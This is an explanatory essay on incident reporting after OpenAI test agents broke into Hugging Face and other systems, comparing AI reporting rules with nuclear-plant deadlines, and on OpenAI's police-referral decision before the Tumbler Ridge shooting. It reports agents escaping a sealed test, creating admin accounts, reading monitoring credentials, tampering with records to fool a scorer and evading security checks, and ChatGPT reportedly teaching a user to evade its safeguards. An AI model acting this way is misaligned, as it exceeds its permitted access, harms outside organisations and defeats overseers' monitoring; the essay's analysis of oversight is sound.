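Most of this explanation rests on OpenAI's own account. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and investigation from their review, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. They can therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's staff made the decisions they made in May, June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so more evidence may emerge.

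### How the two companies found the connection

The AI models that Hugging Face uses to sort through its security data flagged the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. The attack had already slowed by 13 July, when staff locked out the remaining agents. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably ended the agents' runs, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attack.

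Hugging Face then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial AI models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company published the disclosure three days after the lockout, when it had informed law enforcement but was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customer data.

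OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer. During its investigation, Hugging Face eventually found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, which would have identified the source. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the name by 17 July. If it had, the two companies were in contact and together had enough information to identify the source, but neither was yet looking for it.

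The alert on 19 July came from different activity, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. The investigation led responders to an outside account where agents had stored stolen files. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

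On 21 July, OpenAI announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This is misleading. The team had detected agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and by the company's later account, those agents played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the break-in first.

The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but found another version still in light use on 29 July. Its responders had the authority to stop the tests, but lacked a quick way to find and halt every copy.

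### The Medicare portal and other intrusions

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was after the first sighting of the message board and before the alert of 27 June. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The 84 days consist of the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to report it. These delays were 44 and 40 days if OpenAI discovered the access on 1 August, or 74 and 10 days if it did so on 31 August. Either way, more than half of the time passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. A reporting deadline could not have shortened that first delay; only better detection could have.

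It is unclear why OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days after the discovery to tell the government. A company may first want to establish which agent was responsible and what it accessed. But the government also needed to examine its own records, and it could not start until it knew about the access.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, has itself been slow to report breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency reported 117 of them (71%) 50 or more days after becoming aware of them. OpenAI took fewer than 50 days even on the least favourable date, although it was notifying the victim rather than a regulator.

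Other developers found intrusions once they knew what to look for. Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts on 23 July. A week later it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios notes that Meta also acknowledged its models had hacked real systems during testing, and Google has disclosed an intrusion too.

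| Event | First detection | Who detected it | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | The victim already knew of the attack, and learned its source on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents in the Medicare portal, 18 June | August | OpenAI | 10 September | Unknown |
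| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | About 23 July | Anthropic | Unknown | 30 July |
| Meta's models, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August |
| Google's models, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this in an update on 28 July and promised to keep notifying the services' owners. One company, the cloud provider Modal, had heard on 13 July, when Hugging Face contacted it to shut the agents out of a customer's application. That was a week before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

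### Fifteen minutes at a nuclear plant

US nuclear plants have to report serious events within minutes or hours. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are readings or events assigned in advance to one of four emergency classes, so the crew does not have to debate how serious a situation is. From least to most severe, the classes are an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency.

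The NRC's emergency planning rules give the plant 15 minutes to declare an emergency. The clock starts when operators have access to readings that show an emergency action level has been exceeded, whether or not they have understood them. The plant then has another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.72, it must call the NRC immediately after that, and no later than one hour after the declaration.

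The same rule covers less urgent events. A plant has one hour to report that it deliberately departed from its licence conditions to protect the public, and four hours to report that it has begun a shutdown its operating rules require. It has eight hours to report serious degradation of a safety barrier, such as the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor head.

Suppose a plant's displays show at 2:00 a.m. that coolant is leaking faster than the threshold for an alert. The crew suspects a faulty sensor and does not accept that the leak is real until 2:12. The shift manager then has three minutes left to declare the alert, because the 15 minutes started at 2:00. If the manager declares it at 2:15, the plant must notify the state by 2:30 and the NRC by 3:15. If the crew begins a required shutdown at 2:40, the plant must report that to the NRC by 6:40, and can do so in its call about the alert.

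These deadlines were in force in 2025. Some may change, because in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026.

### When an AI developer has to report

The rules for AI developers allow days instead of minutes, and they apply to fewer events.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

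New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in running a power grid. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will apply to little in December 2026. The Act's requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models already apply, and developers can sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet them.

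| Rule | Time allowed | When the time starts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear emergency declaration | 15 minutes | When the readings become available to operators | In force, subject to the NRC's revision |
| US nuclear notice to the NRC of an emergency | 1 hour | When the plant declares the emergency | In force, subject to the revision |
| US nuclear notices of lesser events | 1, 4 or 8 hours | When the event occurs | In force, subject to the revision |
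| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | When the developer discovers the incident | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider becomes aware of the incident | High-risk duties postponed |
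| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Applies to companies that signed it |

It is doubtful that SB 53 covers the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Some agents did try to get around OpenAI's automated security checks, and agents had tampered with records in at least 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. But the tampering they found consisted of small experiments meant to fool the test's automated scorer, and the agents rarely considered how to mislead people. OpenAI could argue that this does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator could reply that a few hundred agents had taken over part of another company's systems without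 human direction.

If the law applies, and discovery means the day OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, the report was due by 4 August. OpenAI had published the main facts two weeks earlier. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and that period would have ended on 25 July. The code applies less clearly to the research model, which OpenAI never meant to sell, than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

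OpenAI discovered the access to the Medicare portal in August. A 72-hour deadline would have expired before 10 September whatever the day of the discovery, and so would a 15-day deadline, unless the discovery was on 26 August or later. But it is unclear whether access to a government portal counts as a critical safety incident in California or a serious incident in Europe. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's three intrusions and to those at Meta and Google.

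These rules also require reports to public authorities but do not require the developer to tell the victim. A report to California's emergency office would not have helped Australian officials unless somebody passed it on. Data protection laws may require separate notices, but usually only if an intruder reached personal information, which can take weeks to establish.

### What counts as discovery

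Under the AI rules, the reporting period begins when a company discovers or becomes aware of an event. This is fair to a company that could not have known about the event, but it gives companies little reason to look for events and leaves open whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, an internal team knew about forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call responders knew that agents were moving through the network. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response knew of a break-in, but still did not know about the message board.

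A deadline that runs from the event avoids this question, but developers could miss it without knowing. OpenAI would have missed any deadline shorter than nine days for the attack on Hugging Face, and any shorter than 44 days for the Medicare portal. Nuclear plants can meet such deadlines because crews watch their reactors continuously and notice most reportable events as they happen, but an AI company that finds an intrusion by reading old transcripts can't report it in time.

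The nuclear 15-minute rule is a useful compromise. Its clock starts when the evidence reaches the people on duty, so slow analysis does not extend the deadline. If the same starting point had applied to OpenAI, the clock would have started no later than 27 June, when the monitoring tool raised its alert. A 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack, and a 15-day report on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

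Such a rule needs a list of thresholds, as nuclear plants have. Two obvious ones would be agents reaching the internet from a sealed test and agents gaining administrator access to a service meant to contain them. Both are fairly easy to define, and staff could report them without first deciding whether a model is "misaligned".

An early report would have made somebody outside the project ask why the tests were still running. That question apparently had little effect inside OpenAI until the agents attacked the company's own systems. A report would not have guaranteed that anyone acted, though. NRC inspectors knew about the leakage and rusty filters at Davis-Besse for years and did not put the evidence together.

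### Whether short deadlines produce poor reports

The main argument against short deadlines is that the first account of a complicated event is often wrong. A company under pressure may send a vague notice, or one written mainly by lawyers. Preparing the notice can also distract the people trying to stop the damage. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 collections of files the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created.

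The Hugging Face case gives this argument some support. OpenAI referred to a "pre-release model" in its first statement, then explained a week later that it had never intended to release the model. It also said in the first statement that the agents were trying to get solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60% had this as their main aim and roughly 30% were looking for solutions or other agents' records. AI agents classified the sample, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

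The investigators could not draw confident conclusions after their first visit to OpenAI, which ended on 31 July, partly because they received the full record of the message board late on the last day. They returned twice in August and substantially revised their findings each time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower first one could give the public basic facts sooner.

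That is a good reply to the objection, because a first notice has to state what happened, which systems are affected and whether the danger is over, but not the cause. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that changing an account is not a reporting failure if the company dates each correction, so that readers can see what it knew and when. OpenAI did this by placing dated updates above its original statement.

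Existing rules allow for reports in stages. After its first call, a nuclear plant must tell the NRC if the situation worsens and keep a telephone line open if the NRC asks. For many events, it must also send a written report within 60 days. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, and the EU code calls for updates until the incident is over. Nuclear plants also assign outside calls to a communicator so the rest of the crew can deal with the emergency.

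Hugging Face's disclosure shows that an incomplete report can be useful. The company did not know who had attacked it or which model the attackers had used, and it wrongly thought a criminal might have removed the model's restrictions. But the disclosure warned users to replace their access tokens and gave OpenAI a reason to contact the company. Hugging Face could not have given a complete account until OpenAI identified itself, which might have taken longer if OpenAI had not known of a victim to compare findings with.

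If the thresholds for early notices are low, most notices will concern minor events, and an office that receives many may start to treat them as routine. Better wording cannot remove this problem, but a few precise thresholds would limit it better than a longer deadline, which would also delay the serious reports.

### Changes since July

OpenAI's remedies mostly concern the steps before a report. The company is listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which the on-call staff saw on 27 June. OpenAI is also building one system to find and stop a given kind of test across the whole company, and another to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not answer. The second system would extend the default action to cases where nobody responds, which the 30-minute rule does not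 cover.

OpenAI also plans to decide who can pause work, approve a restart and arrange to notify affected outsiders. Clear authority over restarts would have mattered most on 7 July. The plan calls for notifying outsiders "where appropriate" and sets no deadline, so it would not by itself prevent another delay like the one over the Medicare portal.

Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. By 28 July, OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to help Hugging Face's staff use OpenAI's models for defence. By then, OpenAI was also contributing to Hugging Face's review of the attack.

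Outside investigation remains voluntary. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts and access to its researchers, and did not pay them. It set the dates and questions they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies do not offer it. An investigator with that access could ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June.

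## Reporting dangerous chatbot users to the police

OpenAI also monitors what people type into ChatGPT, and its staff sometimes have to decide whether to warn the police about a user. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not contact the police until after the attack.

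### From the automated flag to the decision

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, told Canada's artificial intelligence minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the ChatGPT account linked to the British Columbia mass shooter. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that the company confirmed staff had considered a referral.

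The details of the internal debate come from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on anonymous sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays the Journal's report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Some of them urged the company's leaders to do so, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*.

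British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province alleges the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral. The province also claims that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuit cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for that claim, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting.

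| Step | What happened | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag, June 2025 | Software detected the account | OpenAI confirms it |
| Human review | Reviewers considered a ban and a police referral | OpenAI confirms it |
| Internal debate | About a dozen employees discussed calling the police | Press report from anonymous sources |
| Recommendation | Reviewers found a credible risk and advised a referral | Allegation in the province's lawsuit |
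| Decision | Altman and other leaders overruled the reviewers | Allegation; OpenAI confirms only that the company decided against a referral |
| Outcome | OpenAI banned the account and told the police only after the attack | OpenAI and the police confirm it |

O'Leary's letter does not identify who made the final decision. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI's earlier policy authorised a small team of reviewers to ban accounts. If the province is right, that team could ban a user but could only advise on calling the police.

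Shutting down a plant usually makes it safer, but banning a dangerous user leaves the person just as dangerous, and the company can no longer monitor them through that account. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her. According to the province, OpenAI held a name, an email address and internet addresses for both accounts. If so, comparing these details might have exposed the second account earlier, although a search by name alone would also match many innocent people.

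### A credible threat that was not imminent

The threshold in June 2025 was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The reviewers could therefore have been right that the risk was credible even if the company's leaders were right that it was not imminent. The attack came about eight months later. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack, alleging that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations from November 2025, so she may not have had a definite plan in June.

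In that case, OpenAI applied its rule correctly, but the rule was inadequate. Davis-Besse had a similar problem with its leakage limit, which allowed the plant to keep running while a small leak did serious damage. A rule that requires a threat to be imminent also needs a way to handle credible threats that are not yet urgent, such as a second assessment by a psychologist. OpenAI has not described any such step in its handling of this account.

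OpenAI may also have missed a later chance to report the account. O'Leary wrote that over the months before her letter of 26 February, the company had changed its referral criteria so that a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She did not say when the criteria changed or whether staff had reviewed accounts they had already banned. If the change came before the attack, such a review could have led to a warning in time.

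Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements without the conversations. OpenAI gave them to the police after the attack but refused to show them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist later revealed some of them. He found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter to get around its own safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

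### How a threat differs from an abnormal reading

A reviewer who reads a user's description of a shooting has to judge whether it is a plan, fiction, an expression of anger or a question about the news. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that automated systems can pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent. More text from the same user may help, but it is not an independent measurement. In a control room, by contrast, a tank has a definite level, and an operator who doubts the display can send someone to read another gauge.

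The harm also happens outside the system the company controls. OpenAI can end a conversation, but it cannot search a house or remove a gun. It has to persuade someone else to act, perhaps in another country, and that person may need evidence OpenAI does not have.

When an AI company reports a harmless user to the police, the false alarm mainly hurts the user. An innocent ChatGPT user may find the police at the door because of something they wrote in private. OpenAI cited this risk as a reason for restraint, saying that an unannounced visit could distress a young person and their family, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). By contrast, when a refinery shuts down unnecessarily, its owner loses money but also benefits from a cautious policy over time.

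At Tumbler Ridge, the police had information that OpenAI's reviewers lacked. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. Neither this history nor the conversations OpenAI had were conclusive, but together they were more worrying than either alone.

That history also makes it harder to know what a warning would have achieved. The province claims in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, also polices Tumbler Ridge. A call might have led officers to remove the guns again or keep them for longer, but they already knew about the household and had still returned the guns.

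### How many innocent people a lower threshold would affect

The base rate of real danger is far lower among chatbot users than in a plant. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a year, and 100 of them, or one in five million, discuss a serious attack they intend to carry out. Suppose also that software flags 90 of those 100, along with one in a thousand of the other users, which is about 500,000 people.

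Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Under a strict rule that requires signs of an imminent attack, they refer 20 of the dangerous users and 100 harmless ones. Under a looser rule, they refer 72 dangerous users and 5,000 harmless ones, even if they dismiss 99% of the false flags.

| Rule | Dangerous users referred, out of 100 | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are dangerous |
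|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Loose | 72 | 5,000 | 1.4% |

The looser rule adds 52 dangerous users and 4,900 harmless ones, or about 94 harmless people for each dangerous one. If the police can stop half of the attacks they hear about, about 190 harmless people are reported for each additional attack prevented. Some people would accept this if a referral meant a short conversation with a police officer, but far fewer would if it often led to an armed raid or weeks in jail.

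The police could make fewer visits by checking their own records first. Suppose they find earlier grounds for concern about half of the dangerous users and 2% of the harmless ones, and visit only those people. Under the looser rule they would then visit 36 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones. That is as many harmless people as under the strict rule without a records check, but nearly twice as many dangerous ones.

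The 5,000 harmless people would still lose their privacy, because the police would receive their conversations. The police would also overlook dangerous users with no record. A company and a police force considering this arrangement would therefore have to agree on what the police may keep after a check finds nothing, and on whom they should visit.

### Referrals since the attack

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make about 800 a year. The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear how much the looser criteria increased the number. It also did not disclose how many referrals led to charges or were false alarms.

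OpenAI linked to a report about a farmer in Brazil as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. He was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

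His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show that he was writing a story or that the chatbot had encouraged him. The referral may have prevented a murder or been a very damaging false alarm, and OpenAI cited the case before that was settled. Going by the dates, he was arrested in June, so his referral cannot be one of the 200.

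Under the procedure OpenAI described in April, trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it. A smaller number of cases go to an in-depth investigation that uses structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. The main words of this threshold have stayed the same, but OpenAI now interprets them more broadly. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal does little for someone whose conversations the police already have.

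O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. OpenAI is also limiting what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons, even when their questions appear harmless, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

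OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including referral counts by country. To judge the referral threshold, readers would also need to know how many referrals the police found baseless and how many attackers OpenAI had flagged but not referred.

### The dispute over a legal duty to report

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has called for Canada-wide standards for all AI companies, including clear thresholds for reporting credible risks (Government of British Columbia, 2026). She argues that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and has also asked for changes to Canada's Criminal Code. OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed the company to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to.

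Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also objects to self-regulation. In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), he contrasts it with a requirement to report violent threats. Under a legal duty, a company that feared embarrassment would find it harder to reject its reviewers' advice to refer a user to the police. But the duty alone would not settle how credible a threat has to be, and a company penalized only for failing to report would have a strong incentive to report too much.

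OpenAI has made the main argument against a lower threshold, which is that over-enforcement distresses families and invades privacy. The company has a commercial interest in users feeling free to confide in ChatGPT, but the argument does not depend on its motives. People who fear that an angry message could bring the police may also stop writing about violent thoughts, and the chatbot could no longer direct them to help.

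Altman has since said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police in this case, according to the German broadcaster DW. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The courts may decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police. Families filed a negligence claim in April, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Tom's Hardware counts 37 US lawsuits over the shooting before British Columbia sued. Kyla Lee, a lawyer, cautions in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026) that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

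The litigation has spread beyond Tumbler Ridge. Florida sued OpenAI in June and is conducting a separate criminal investigation over a shooting at Florida State University. The attorneys general of eight US states sued in October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). These claims concern what the chatbot tells its users as well as whom the company warns. A company could reduce the danger from its chatbot's answers by changing them, without reporting more conversations to the police.
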